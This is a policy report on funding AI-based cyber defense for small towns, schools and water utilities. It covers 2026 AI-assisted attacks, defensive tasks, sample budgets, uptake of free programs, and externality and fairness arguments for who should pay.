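# Who should pay for AI cyber defense for public bodies that cannot defend themselves

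## Which public bodies cannot defend themselves, and what would defensive AI do for them?

Defensive AI is the use of AI models and agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems, or to detect and stop people who break in. Banks, technology companies and national agencies buy or build these tools and employ staff to act on what they find. Many towns, school districts, public hospitals, libraries and water utilities can neither get the tools nor employ the staff. They hold tax records and patients' files, and some of them run the pumps and valves that a town's health depends on. In 2026 attackers began to use AI against public bodies of every size, and an old problem of local budgets became a policy dispute over who should pay to defend bodies that cannot pay for it themselves.

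In this report, a small public body is a local government, school district, public hospital, library or utility with few or no security staff of its own, regardless of the population it serves. A county of 200,000 people with a single security analyst qualifies.

### A water station and its one technician

In late November 2023, hackers left a message on a screen at a small water station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, which maintained water pressure for two rural townships. According to Mehta's *America's Sewer Systems are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks*, an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the hackers had links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and no interest in the townships. They searched the internet for one Israeli-made model of industrial computer, picked out units still on their factory settings, and entered the default password, 1111. They didn't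 need AI to do this, and their search found at least eleven American targets, including a brewery.

A water utility runs two kinds of computer system. Its information technology handles billing, email and the website. Its operational technology monitors and controls physical things such as tank levels, pumps, valves and the machines that feed chlorine into the water. The device near Aliquippa was a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and carries out commands such as starting a pump. Controllers usually report to a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which shows their readings on an operator's screen and sends commands back to them. A utility typically loses data, money or some days of work when attackers break into its information technology, but attackers who break into its operational technology can stop the pumps.

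*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, cites officials and industry representatives who said that control systems that were once largely isolated now connect to office networks and the internet, so an attacker who gets in through an email may be able to reach the plant's control systems. A shortage of staff is much of the reason for these connections. One operator may have to run several small systems spread over a wide area, and remote access lets that operator answer an alarm without a long drive. It also lets the equipment vendor do maintenance without a visit.

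According to GAO, the United States has about 153,000 public water systems, including campgrounds and gas stations with their own supply and some systems owned by private companies. About 80% of community systems, which supply people year-round, are small, meaning that they serve fewer than 3,300 people. Together, these small systems supply only about 8% of the population. Most of the systems that need help serve very few people each, so a program judged by the number of residents it protects would get the best results by leaving them out.

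Less data is available for local government as a whole. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 80% of local respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. That group includes both cities with four analysts and villages with none, and the figure does not show how many have none. An official at the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs the main security cooperative for US state and local bodies, told StateScoop that a city or county office may have one employee for information technology or security, who is busy with daily tasks. In Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level*, a colleague at the same nonprofit gave examples of more makeshift arrangements: the head of technology may also be the school nurse, or may be the town clerk's grandson.

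### What changed in 2026

The best evidence that AI-driven attacks have reached state and local bodies comes from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated November 30, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving software that sets AI agents to work on the stages of a break-in. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA gave no count, and a spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many of the victims were federal (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). The attacks on state and local governments are therefore established, but the number of small bodies among the victims is unknown.

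The FBI also issued a warning on December 5. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. (A Trump administration executive order prescribes the term "super intelligence" for AI, as Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) The FBI did not name any targeted agency.

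Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported much the same on November 24. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though the attackers were exploiting no new kind of weakness, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. CISA agrees that the tools make attacks faster and increase the number of targets without changing the methods. That is still a serious problem for small public bodies, which never had strong security. They were protected because targets like two rural townships were hardly worth a skilled attacker's afternoon, but running an AI agent for that long costs almost nothing.

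Attacks can also move quickly. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a November FBI notice about ARTEX, a freely available attack framework. In some intrusions, attackers using ARTEX went from first targeting to privileged access, meaning administrator-level control, in under three hours. A technician who works forty hours a week is away for more than three-quarters of the week, so an attack that starts on a Friday evening could continue all weekend before the technician returns.

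The July 2026 attacks on American water systems should be considered separately from attacks known to involve AI, although people often mention them together. CISA counted more than 100 systems targeted that month through controllers exposed to the internet. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* lists the effects, which included changed passwords, boil-water notices, and plants that staff had to run by hand. Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, writes of "breaches" at more than 100 utilities, which is slightly stronger than CISA's "targeted". Officials suspected Iranian-backed hackers, and CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* reports this only as a suspicion. Whether AI played any part is unknown, but the method looks much like the one used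 near Aliquippa in 2023, which is a reason not to assume that it did.

State officials had lost confidence in their cybersecurity before the July attacks and the autumn's campaigns. Deloitte, a consulting firm, and the state technology officers' association survey the chief information security officers of the US states. In 2022, 48% were extremely or very confident that they could secure public data. In the 2026 survey, published in April, 22% were. Over the same period, the share who were "not very confident" in the security of local governments and higher education rose from 35% to 63%. These figures are the opinions of officials who have budgets to defend, and they do not measure breaches.

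### What defensive AI does, step by step

Suppose the station near Aliquippa has one technician, who also looks after the office computers, and somebody gives the station a very capable AI model for free. There are seven jobs to do.

The first task is to list what the utility has: every computer, controller, account and outside connection, with its software version. A model can compile much of this from network traffic, invoices and configuration files, but it cannot detect a machine that never connects to the network it monitors. In the July attacks, many of the controllers were connected directly to cellular modems, according to Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026), which relays a report from The Register. Such a controller may not be on the office network at all. An internet scan might find it, but the address would probably point to the phone company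 rather than the utility. Somebody has to inspect the cabinet in person, or remember that a contractor put a modem there years ago.

The next step is to find the flaws, which involves two jobs. The first is to compare the list with published flaws and look for bad settings, which a model can do alone once the list is right. The second is to read source code for mistakes that nobody has noticed before. Frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, have become very good at this, and AI companies restrict access to some of them for that reason. Big suppliers are already seeing the results. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the head of the NCSC said in November that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the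 core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. But a model must have the source code to read it, and the controller's code belongs to the manufacturer.

The third job is to confirm each suspected flaw, since it may be a false alarm or lie in a feature that the utility never switched on. Deloitte warns governments to do this before they divert scarce staff to repairs. A model can copy a web server and attack the copy. But a trial attack on the live controller that doses the chlorine could cause the accident that the utility is trying to prevent. Confirming a flaw there takes a spare unit, a vendor's test bench, or a person who reads the settings and makes a judgment.

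Then the utility has to rank the flaws that remain. A model can rank them by severity, whether attackers are already using them and whether the affected machine faces the internet. Someone who knows the town has to add local facts, such as which pump supplies the nursing home and which fills the swimming pool, but this takes only a little of that person's time.

Who owns the software matters most when it comes to writing a fix. A model can draft and test a patch within hours if the utility wrote the program itself, but the utility has to wait for the vendor to patch anything it bought. The patch then has to be tested for each plant, because plants combine controllers, software versions and pumps differently, often as a contractor left them, and a patch that works at one plant may disrupt another. Mehta cites advice from the US standards agency to test such patches offline or with the vendor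 first. AI may shorten the testing, and Deloitte suggests that agencies try it on one important system first. Someone still has to provide a copy of the plant's set-up for the model to test on.

Software has for years patched office computers without supervision, restarting them overnight, but patching a controller can mean stopping the equipment. Mehta reports that federal auditors found some water operators decline even vital security updates, because their systems cannot stay offline for long and a failed update could interrupt the supply. A better AI model would not change this, because installing the patch would still require a planned outage, an operator on site, and a way to keep the water flowing in the meantime.

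The last job, watching for intruders, never ends. This is where a model has the clearest advantage over a lone technician, since it can read every log entry at any hour. CISA tells defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity and for security tools that someone has switched off, and a model is well suited to spotting both. Acting on the alarm is harder. A model could safely lock one clerk's email account without asking, but it could not safely cut the link between the control room and the pumps without asking, because somebody would then have to go and run the pumps by hand. CISA advises organizations to decide in advance who may take such steps, and to approve and test the steps before they are needed. The station near Aliquippa would need to name one person, and a substitute for when that person is on vacation.

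The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* states that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason is that an attacker's agent can fail a thousand times with almost no harm to its owner, whereas a defender's agent that makes one mistake on a live water plant may cut off the supply.

### What scanning code cannot cure

Much of the public excitement about AI and security is about the second job, finding unknown flaws in code. That would not have helped near Aliquippa, where the attackers needed only the factory password and a controller that anyone on the internet could reach.

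CISA recommends five ways to reduce exposure to AI-driven attacks: take machines off the open internet, install patches promptly, require a login method that resists phishing, give each account only the permissions it needs, and divide the network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. Only patching has much to do with flaws in code, and small bodies write little code of their own. Their software comes from vendors and often runs on the vendors' machines. A security executive at Nozomi Networks told Axios that many industrial control systems date from decades ago, when designers gave little thought to checking who was sending a command. A perfect scan of such a controller would show that the utility should replace it. The executive also warned against adding AI to a badly run network, saying "you're going to have a whole lot of crappy cybersecurity problems to solve".

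Code scanning can still help these bodies indirectly, when manufacturers scan their own products. Mehta reviewed 713 federal advisories on control-system flaws affecting the water sector and found that just over half concerned products from four companies (Siemens, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and ABB). This counts advisories, not installed equipment, but it suggests that a few suppliers could remove many flaws at the source. The townships benefit only when someone installs the update. Until then, publishing a patch may even hurt them, since attackers can use it to locate the flaw.

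Defensive AI can also help with basic security. A model can check whether a login page still accepts the factory password, draft the firewall rule that takes a controller off the internet, and guide the town clerk, in plain English, through setting up safer logins. For most small bodies, this help is probably worth more than finding unknown flaws. Someone must still change the password, make sure the vendor can get in for maintenance afterwards, and answer for the result. Whoever pays for defensive AI will therefore also have to fund or find people to do this work.

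There are four main ways to provide and pay for this defense. Lawmakers could require AI and software companies to supply, fund or take responsibility for it. Governments or donors could subsidize managed services, in which an outside firm or agency does the security work, usually around the clock. A government agency could run the tools itself and offer them free to small bodies. Or the bodies could form cooperatives and split the cost of shared services.

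## What does it cost to defend one small public body, and is money what it lacks most?

Under any of these arrangements, somebody has to pay for roughly the same things: AI models, people to watch the town's network, hours of repair work, and new equipment where repair is impossible. A hypothetical water utility that serves 5,000 people illustrates the combined cost. It has 25 office computers, a few controllers and one technician.

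### A yearly budget

Monitoring office computers is cheap. The Center for Internet Security charges public bodies between $54 and $72 per device a year, with no minimum order, according to its *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* (SLTT stands for state, local, tribal and territorial). Its analysts work around the clock, so they are on duty after a public body's own technician has gone home. Software of this kind runs on office computers and generally not on controllers. A utility that also wants its network traffic monitored can rent a sensor, from $1,130 a month with hardware. The nonprofit also charges small bodies $1,495 a year to belong to its cooperative, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC).

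Prices for work on the plant itself are harder to find. New York State has estimated some of them because, from 2027, it will require water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to run a cybersecurity program. State officials expect an inventory of a smaller system's equipment to cost up to about $25,000, according to The Record's *New York unveils new cyber regulations, $2.5 million grant program*. The state will also give grants of up to $100,000 for upgrades, according to The Record's *New York cyber regulations for water organizations to take effect in 2027*. The grant limit is only a rough guide to what the state thinks a round of upgrades costs.

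The bill for AI models depends on how much the technician uses them. OpenAI offers verified government bodies one tier of its defensive models at half the commercial price.

| Item | Yearly cost | Basis | After a 13-fold fall in AI prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of office computers | $1,800 | $72 per device (Center for Internet Security). Assumption: 25 computers | $1,800 |
| MS-ISAC membership | $1,495 | Listed fee | $1,495 |
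| Network sensor | $13,560 | $1,130 a month | $13,560 |
| Model usage | $1,000 | Assumption: $2,000 of use before the 50% discount | $77 |
| Repairs by a contractor | $24,000 | Assumptions: 240 hours, $100 an hour | $24,000 |
| Equipment inventory | $5,000 | New York's upper estimate. Assumption: one inventory every five years | $5,000 |
| Replacement of old equipment | $10,000 | New York's largest upgrade grant. Assumption: one round every ten years | $10,000 |
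| Total | $56,855 | | $55,932 |

A utility that bought only the membership and the cheapest monitoring would pay $2,845 a year. It would get good warnings, but the technician would have to act on all of them. The full budget is twenty times as large, mostly because of work and equipment on site. Repairs would be the largest item even if the contractor charged $60 an hour.

New York's own estimate is much higher, at up to $150,000 a year. But that maximum is for systems serving as many as 50,000 people, and the state's rules include duties that the table omits, such as staff training and incident planning. The table also leaves out the technician's salary and the cost of any successful attack.

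### What cheaper AI would save

AI prices are falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games. On average, that price fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents a question in January 2025, and within 18 months the price had fallen to 0.04 cents.

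If the utility's model bill fell at that rate, it would be $77 after a year, and the whole budget would shrink by less than 2%. Estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark and only a 3.23-fold fall on a harder one. The difference hardly matters for this utility, since even free models would save it only $1,000. It would matter for a utility that ran agents day and night and spent more on models than on repairs.

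Roodman and Bye measured the price of a fixed level of performance, but a utility whose attackers keep getting better models will probably want better ones too, so its bill may not fall at all. They also found that the quarterly decline in price slows from 66% when a level of performance is new to 32% two years later.

Cheaper AI could lower some of the other costs indirectly. The monitoring center might need fewer analysts, and the inventory might take less time. But a new controller and an hour of a contractor's time at the plant will cost the same however cheap the models get, so AI could cut the repair bill only by reducing the number of hours.

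### Forty flaws and five spare hours

The budget includes 240 hours of repairs, on the assumption that a model finds and confirms 40 flaws and that each takes six hours to fix. For each flaw, somebody has to read the vendor's instructions, make a backup, arrange an outage, install the patch and check that the pumps still run. A technician with five spare hours a week would need 48 weeks to fix them all.

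All three numbers are assumptions, but they show how easily models could find flaws faster than the technician can fix them. The technician has 260 spare hours a year, enough to fix 43 flaws. If the models find more than that each year, the backlog never clears, and better scanning only makes it longer. Axios reports that some state and local bodies are in no hurry to get frontier models because they don't have the capacity to use them.

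Automated patching could change the result a lot, depending on where the flaws are. Suppose a model patches office computers so reliably that the technician needs only half an hour to check each repair, while a flaw in a controller still takes six hours.

| Case | Hours | Weeks at five hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| No automation: 40 flaws at six hours | 240 | 48 |
| AI halves the time for every flaw | 120 | 24 |
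| Automation on office computers only: 10 office flaws, 30 controller flaws | 185 | 37 |
| Automation on office computers only: 30 office flaws, 10 controller flaws | 75 | 15 |
| Automation everywhere: 40 flaws at half an hour | 20 | 4 |

The same tool therefore cuts the wait by more than two-thirds at a utility whose flaws are mostly in the office, but by less than a quarter at one whose flaws are mostly in the plant. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) provides a little evidence from real plants. It describes help the company offered after the recent attacks on water systems, which teams used to develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running. The company doesn't give the number of utilities or the hours of work, so we can't tell from its account which row of the table is closest to the truth.

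The danger is also less evenly spread than the 48 weeks suggest. If the technician starts with the five worst flaws, they will be fixed in six weeks. Some repairs take minutes, such as setting the new password that would have kept the hackers out near Aliquippa. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says many fixes are free or cheap. It also says it directly eliminated 350 vulnerabilities in 2025. At 40 flaws per utility, that would be enough for fewer than nine utilities.

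Money can shorten the wait. A contractor working full time would do the 240 hours in six weeks, for $24,000.

### What the headline sums come to

OpenAI's commitment to defenders of essential services is worth $1 billion. Split equally among the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States (Geller, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*, 2026), it would give each one about $20,000. The federal State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program had $91.7 million for fiscal 2025, or about $1,000 for each of the country's roughly 90,000 local governments. EPA's figure comes from *Limiting Access to Cyber Support for Water Sector Leaves Communities Vulnerable* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank.

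| Program | Total | Divided among | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's subsidized access, training and support | $1 billion | 50,000 community water systems | $20,000 |
| Federal grants for state and local cybersecurity, fiscal 2025 | $91.7 million | About 90,000 local governments | About $1,000 |
| New York's water grants | $2.5 million | 318 water systems under the new rules | About $7,900 |
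| EPA's water grants | $9.5 million | About 5,000 systems serving 10,000 people or more | About $1,900 |

In cash, $20,000 would pay the contractor for 200 hours, enough to fix 33 of the 40 flaws. But OpenAI is mostly offering use of its models. At the assumed rate, $20,000 of model use would last the example utility ten years, and OpenAI wants the whole commitment used within about six months. The utility couldn't usefully spend the $20,000 that fast. The offer also includes training and technical support, which might save the technician some hours.

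The $1,000 from the federal grants would pay for ten hours of the contractor's time, or for work on one flaw and part of another. New York's $7,900 would cover about a third of an inventory, and officials there admit that the grants will probably not meet the full cost of the rules.

Nobody divides the money equally, so these shares are only for comparison. OpenAI's offer is also open to power companies, community banks, nonprofits and others, in several countries. New York is offering $50,000 for an assessment, and at that rate its fund would run out after 50. EPA planned to give its $9.5 million to six systems, nearly $1.6 million each on average, and to exclude any that serve fewer than 10,000 people. FDD notes that the winners could even spend the money on storm protection.

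An equal split also doesn't account for the savings from buying for many bodies at once. In states of 15 to 25 million people, statewide membership of MS-ISAC works out to between $400 and $900 per body. A small town that joins alone pays $1,495. So $1,000 per town would cover membership if the state bought it, but not if each town joined alone.

### When the help is free

If price were the main obstacle, small bodies would take up free help eagerly. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a pilot that tested this by offering free training to small and medium-sized utilities. The institute, with Microsoft as sponsor and FDD as a partner, hoped to enroll up to 200 of them over two years.

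Each utility chose one employee as its "cyber leader", who took an online course on passwords and safer logins, software updates, phishing, and the safe storage and sharing of files. The institute also offered a free coach who met regularly with that employee. To finish, the utility had to write an incident response plan and other policies, list its equipment, and train its staff. The institute expected this to take about six weeks.

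The institute's staff telephoned more than 1,000 utilities and spoke at conferences. Of the utilities, 113 submitted a form expressing interest (another passage of the same report gives 161), 72 began the course and 43 finished. Most participants needed much longer than six weeks because they were short of staff and had trouble finding the time. More than 90% of the 57 participants who answered a survey said that they understood the basics better. When asked what might stop them from acting on what they had learned, they most often chose a lack of security personnel (26 answers) and a lack of funding (24). The institute concluded that free help is not enough, and that utilities also need someone to help them do the work.

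That conclusion is plausible, but one of the numbers behind it is wrong. The institute reports that 76.7% of the utilities with a coach finished, compared with 23.3% of those without. Twelve of the 72 starters had no coach, so 60 had one, and 76.7% of 60 is 46, more than the 43 that finished in total. The two percentages also add up to 100, so they are probably shares of the 43 finishers, 33 with a coach and 10 without. In that case, 10 of the 12 utilities without a coach finished, but only 33 of the 60 with one did. This wouldn't prove that coaching does harm, since the utilities that declined a coach may have been more capable. But the pilot provides no evidence that coaching raised completion. The case for hands-on help has to rest on what the participants said about their lack of staff, and the utilities that dropped out gave no reasons.

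Other free programs have also reached few utilities. WaterISAC, the water industry's center for sharing security information, reported that 165 utilities had enrolled in CISA's free vulnerability scanning by July 2023, about one in a thousand. The Water Watch Center, which opened in August 2026, pays security firms to monitor small water utilities. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that more than 100 systems had contacted the center by late November. More than 45,000 systems are small enough to qualify. The center had been open for only three months, though, and because it depends on donations, it might not be able to serve thousands of utilities if they applied.

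A lack of staff cannot explain all of this, because signing up for a scan takes very little work. Many utilities may not have heard of the offer, or may not have trusted it. In the training pilot, cold calls brought in only a handful of participants, and most of the utilities that finished had come through an industry or state association. The Water Watch Center has that advantage because the National Rural Water Association helps run it (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). Free membership of MS-ISAC attracted far more organizations than any of these programs, with just over 19,000 at its peak.

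### Money or people?

The pilot's participants put a lack of staff slightly ahead of a lack of money. But in a much larger 2024 survey of state and local bodies, 73% named insufficient funding as a challenge and only 33% named a shortage of cybersecurity professionals. The Center for Internet Security quotes these figures in a post that advertises its services, but the gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason.

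The two results conflict less than they seem to. A town with no security staff usually has none because it can't afford any, so its clerk could truthfully choose either answer. Small bodies lack money, but they lack staff time most, and money helps to the extent that they can spend it on that time. Paying a contractor adds to the technician's five spare hours, which model credits and free courses use up.

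FDD and the Cyber Readiness Institute both favor paying for such time by extending the "circuit rider" program to cybersecurity, as a bill in Congress would do. Circuit riders are technicians who already travel between small rural water systems to help with ordinary problems. A rider who works 1,600 hours a year could do the repairs for six or seven utilities like the one in the example. If automated patching cut the work to 75 hours per utility, as in the case with 30 office flaws, the same rider could serve 21.

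At the contractor's rate, repairs for all 45,000 small systems would cost about $1.1 billion a year without automation and about $340 million with it. Both figures are probably too high, because most of these systems serve far fewer than 5,000 people and have less equipment to repair. But the cost would recur every year, while the $1 billion OpenAI has promised is a one-time commitment.

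## On what grounds should anyone else pay?

Outsiders have a selfish reason to help pay for a town's defense if an attack on the town would hurt them too. Economists call such effects externalities, meaning harms or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. Even a careful town council may buy too little security if it counts only its own losses.

### A good purchase that the town declines

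Suppose a town has a 10% chance each year of a serious attack. An attack would cost the town $500,000 and others $1.5 million. The others might be patients at a regional hospital that uses the town's water, or businesses in the next county. A monitoring service that costs $40,000 a year would halve the chance of an attack.

| | Town | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without the service | $50,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
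| Expected yearly loss with the service | $25,000 | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Gain from the service | $25,000 | $75,000 | $100,000 |

The town declines the service because it would pay $40,000 to save itself $25,000, even though the service would save the town and everyone else a combined $100,000. The others could cover the town's $15,000 shortfall with a subsidy and still be $60,000 better off. They could pay up to $75,000 without losing money, but these figures don't determine how much they should pay within that range, or which of them should pay it.

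The result depends heavily on who the others are. If most of the $1.5 million falls on the town's own residents, who have to boil their water and close their shops, the town doesn't need outside money to correct the council's decision, because the residents can vote for a council that taxes them and buys the service. This matters particularly for water. Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) points out that water systems, unlike electricity networks, are generally not connected to one another, so a disruption usually stays within one community. And if the total loss were below $800,000, the service would not be worth $40,000 to anyone.

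A higher risk can also remove the case for this subsidy. If AI doubled the yearly chance of an attack to 20%, the service would save the town $50,000, and the town would have good reason to buy it without help. A town that still declined would probably be short of cash or staff, and a loan or a shared technician might help it more than a discount.

### When one body's security depends on another's

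Some small bodies do share risks, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that how their efforts combine affects how much each will do. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies Hirshleifer's three cases to computer systems and illustrates them with city walls. The city's safety may depend on the total work everyone puts into one wall (total effort), on the wall's lowest point (weakest link), or, if there are several walls, on the highest one (best shot).

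In Varian's model, each member chooses an effort x to maximize P(F)v − cx, where v is what the member gains if the system holds, c is the cost of a unit of effort, and P(F) is the probability that the system holds. F is the sum of everyone's efforts (total effort), the maximum (best shot) or the minimum (weakest link). With total effort or best shot, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the rest free-ride. That member counts only its own benefit, so it does too little. With a weakest link, nobody gains by doing more than the least active member, so the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all.

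Three offices on one county network illustrate how a subsidy could fix a weakest link. They value security equally, but an hour of security work costs two of them $50 and the third $200. Without a subsidy, all three stop when another hour is no longer worth $200 to the third office. Varian's model implies that they should continue until another hour is worth only $100 to each office, the average cost. If the two lower-cost offices each give the third $50 for every hour it works, all three pay $100 an hour and reach that level with no outside money.

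If the offices had identical costs and benefits, they could reach the right level of security without any transfer. In experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) also found the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games. The weakest-link argument therefore justifies a subsidy mainly where some members find security much harder to afford than others, which is common among small public bodies.

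The theory was not written with these bodies in mind, but their risks can be matched to it roughly as follows.

| Risk | How efforts combine | Whom to fund |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders cross a network that a school, a clerk and a sheriff share | Weakest link | The member that finds security hardest to afford |
| Many bodies report attacks to a common warning center | Total effort | Whoever adds the most useful reports per dollar, often a larger body |
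| Thousands of utilities use a controller with the same flaw | Best shot | The manufacturer, or one expert team |
| Attackers break into a stand-alone water plant | None of the three | Depends on who else would suffer |

People often use "weakest link" more loosely in political debate. John Gilligan, who heads the Center for Internet Security, told CBN News that attackers look for the weakest link and often find it in towns and school districts (*Defunding of Local Cyber Defense Network Sparks National Security Warnings*). He describes well how attackers choose among targets, but most of those targets don't depend on each other. When one town's pumps stop, the next town's keep running. A town that improves its defenses may even send attackers to its neighbor, in which case part of the subsidy only moves the harm. AI may weaken this effect, since an attacker who can try every town has less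 need to choose.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) explains why bodies that do share a network might all stay unprotected even though protection would save them money. Its main example is two airlines that exchange baggage, but the same numbers work for two towns if the amounts are read as thousands of dollars. An unprotected town has a 20% chance of being attacked directly and a 10% chance of passing an attack on to its neighbor. An attack costs the victim $1 million. Protection costs $185,000 and stops direct attacks, but not those that arrive through the neighbor.

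| | Neighbor protects itself | Neighbor does not |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to a town that protects itself | $185,000 | $285,000 |
| Expected cost to a town that does not | $200,000 | $280,000 |

Each town does better by copying the other. If both are unprotected, each expects to lose $280,000 and neither gains by protecting itself first, although both would save $95,000 by doing so together. A subsidy of slightly more than $5,000 would be enough to persuade one town to protect itself. The other would then follow without a subsidy, and neither would have a reason to stop. A rule requiring both to act, or a believable promise between them, would work as well and cost the taxpayer nothing.

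More members make the problem worse. If every other town on the network is unprotected, the most a town would willingly pay for protection falls from $180,000 with one neighbor to about $77,000 with nine and about $1,100 with 49. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003), a later paper on members that differ from one another, gives conditions under which a change by some members leads the rest to change too. So on a shared network, a funder might do better to pay the full cost of protection for a few well-chosen members than to give all of them a small discount.

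### Five principles for dividing the bill

Externalities explain why a subsidy may be worth paying. Arguments over who owes it usually rely on one of five principles, each of which implies a different payer.

**Those who create the risk should pay.** A manufacturer that sells controllers with the password 1111 makes attacks on water plants more likely, and an AI company may do the same if its model writes the attacker's code. On this principle, both should pay to prevent such attacks, through lawsuits, a levy or a duty to supply tools.

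But neither company attacked anyone, and the utility that kept the factory password also added to the risk. With so many contributors, tracing blame can be very expensive. Kunreuther and Heal recall that investigators of the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 needed many months of forensic work to establish which bag had carried the bomb. A levy on a whole industry avoids this problem because it charges companies for average risk. It is less fair to careful companies, unless the rate depends on their record.

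The case for making manufacturers pay is currently stronger than the case for making AI companies pay. Federal agencies have warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at industrial controllers, according to Route Fifty's *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (2026). But a software executive told the same outlet that hackers need only exploit "weaknesses that we know we should have patched long ago".

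**Those who can prevent the harm most cheaply should pay.** The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accident law, and Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, credits his work with giving the field much of its language, including the phrase "cheapest cost avoider". The argument assumes that society wants to minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, and that a party will prevent a loss it must bear when prevention costs less. The loss should therefore fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, ask which party is in the best position to compare the two costs and act on the comparison. For new controllers, that is probably the manufacturer, which can make every unit require a new password when it first starts. For controllers already in the plant, it is probably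 the utility.

According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo doubts that courts can find this party, because technology keeps changing and nobody can measure social cost objectively. Varian argues that putting the whole loss on one party works when one party's effort can replace another's, but not in a weakest-link system, where everyone has to contribute. For such systems, he recommends setting a standard of due care for each party and holding liable only those who fall short. This standard also answers much of Rizzo's objection, since a court or regulator can recognize that leaving a factory password unchanged is careless without calculating the cheapest overall solution.

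A harder problem is that the small body that could prevent an attack most cheaply may still be unable to afford it. A technician can change a password in minutes, but threatening a town with liability doesn't give it the money to hire one. The principle is therefore more useful for deciding who should do the work than who should fund it.

**Those who benefit should pay.** If nobody else has a duty to provide a service, the people who receive it should pay in proportion to what they get from it. In the calculation above, the town receives a quarter of the benefit, so it would pay $10,000 of the $40,000 and the others would pay $30,000. The $30,000 is twice the subsidy needed to change the town's mind, so a funder who cares only about results would offer less than one who cares about fair shares.

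Air travel is a precedent for charging users. Reason Foundation's *Airport Policy and Security Newsletter #55* contrasts an "insurance" view, under which people who use an attractive target pay to protect it, with a "national defense" view, under which all taxpayers pay. Airlines generally prefer the second. In practice, passengers often pay a flat security charge, and *IT Interdependence and the Economic Fairness of Cyber-security Regulations for Civil Aviation* puts the US charge at $5.60. For the example utility with 5,000 customers, the full yearly security budget of $56,855 comes to about $11 per customer, which most towns could add to the water bill.

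The objection is that small systems have fewer customers to share the cost. With 500 customers, the same budget would come to $114 each. This overstates the difference, since a smaller plant needs less equipment, but some costs don't shrink with the number of customers. Defenders of the principle can reply that high costs per person are part of living in a small place, as they are for roads. Whether people accept that reply depends on whether they think safe water is a service like any other.

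**Those most able to pay should pay.** People who hold this view usually argue that everyone is entitled to certain basic services, including safe water, whatever the local tax base. Some towns can't protect these services without giving up others that matter as much. Richer taxpayers or companies should cover the cost because they would sacrifice less.

Wealth alone, however, doesn't make a company responsible for a town's water pump. If it did, a rich AI company would also owe the town a new school roof. The principle gives no reason to single out one rich industry, so the best answer is to pay through general taxes or a charge on everyone. Giving the full example budget to each of the country's roughly 40,000 small community water systems would cost a manageable sum, at most about $2.3 billion a year. That is about $7 for each of the 324 million people who, according to the Congressional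 Research Service, get their water from a community system of any size.

**The national government has a duty to protect every part of the country from foreign states.** Foreign states attack towns' computers, so the national government should pay to defend them. Robert Beach, the chief technology officer of Cocoa, Florida, told CBN News that it is untenable for local governments to face Russia, China, Iran and North Korea "on municipal budgets".

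Varian's model of one attacker and one defender supports Beach's complaint. The attacker gives up if its cost of effort, relative to what it hopes to gain, is higher than the defender's cost relative to what the defender stands to lose. Otherwise the defender has to spend as much as it can, and the attack continues anyway. A hostile state may value disruption in America highly, and AI reduces its costs, while a town counts only its own losses. A town left to defend itself will therefore probably have the higher relative cost.

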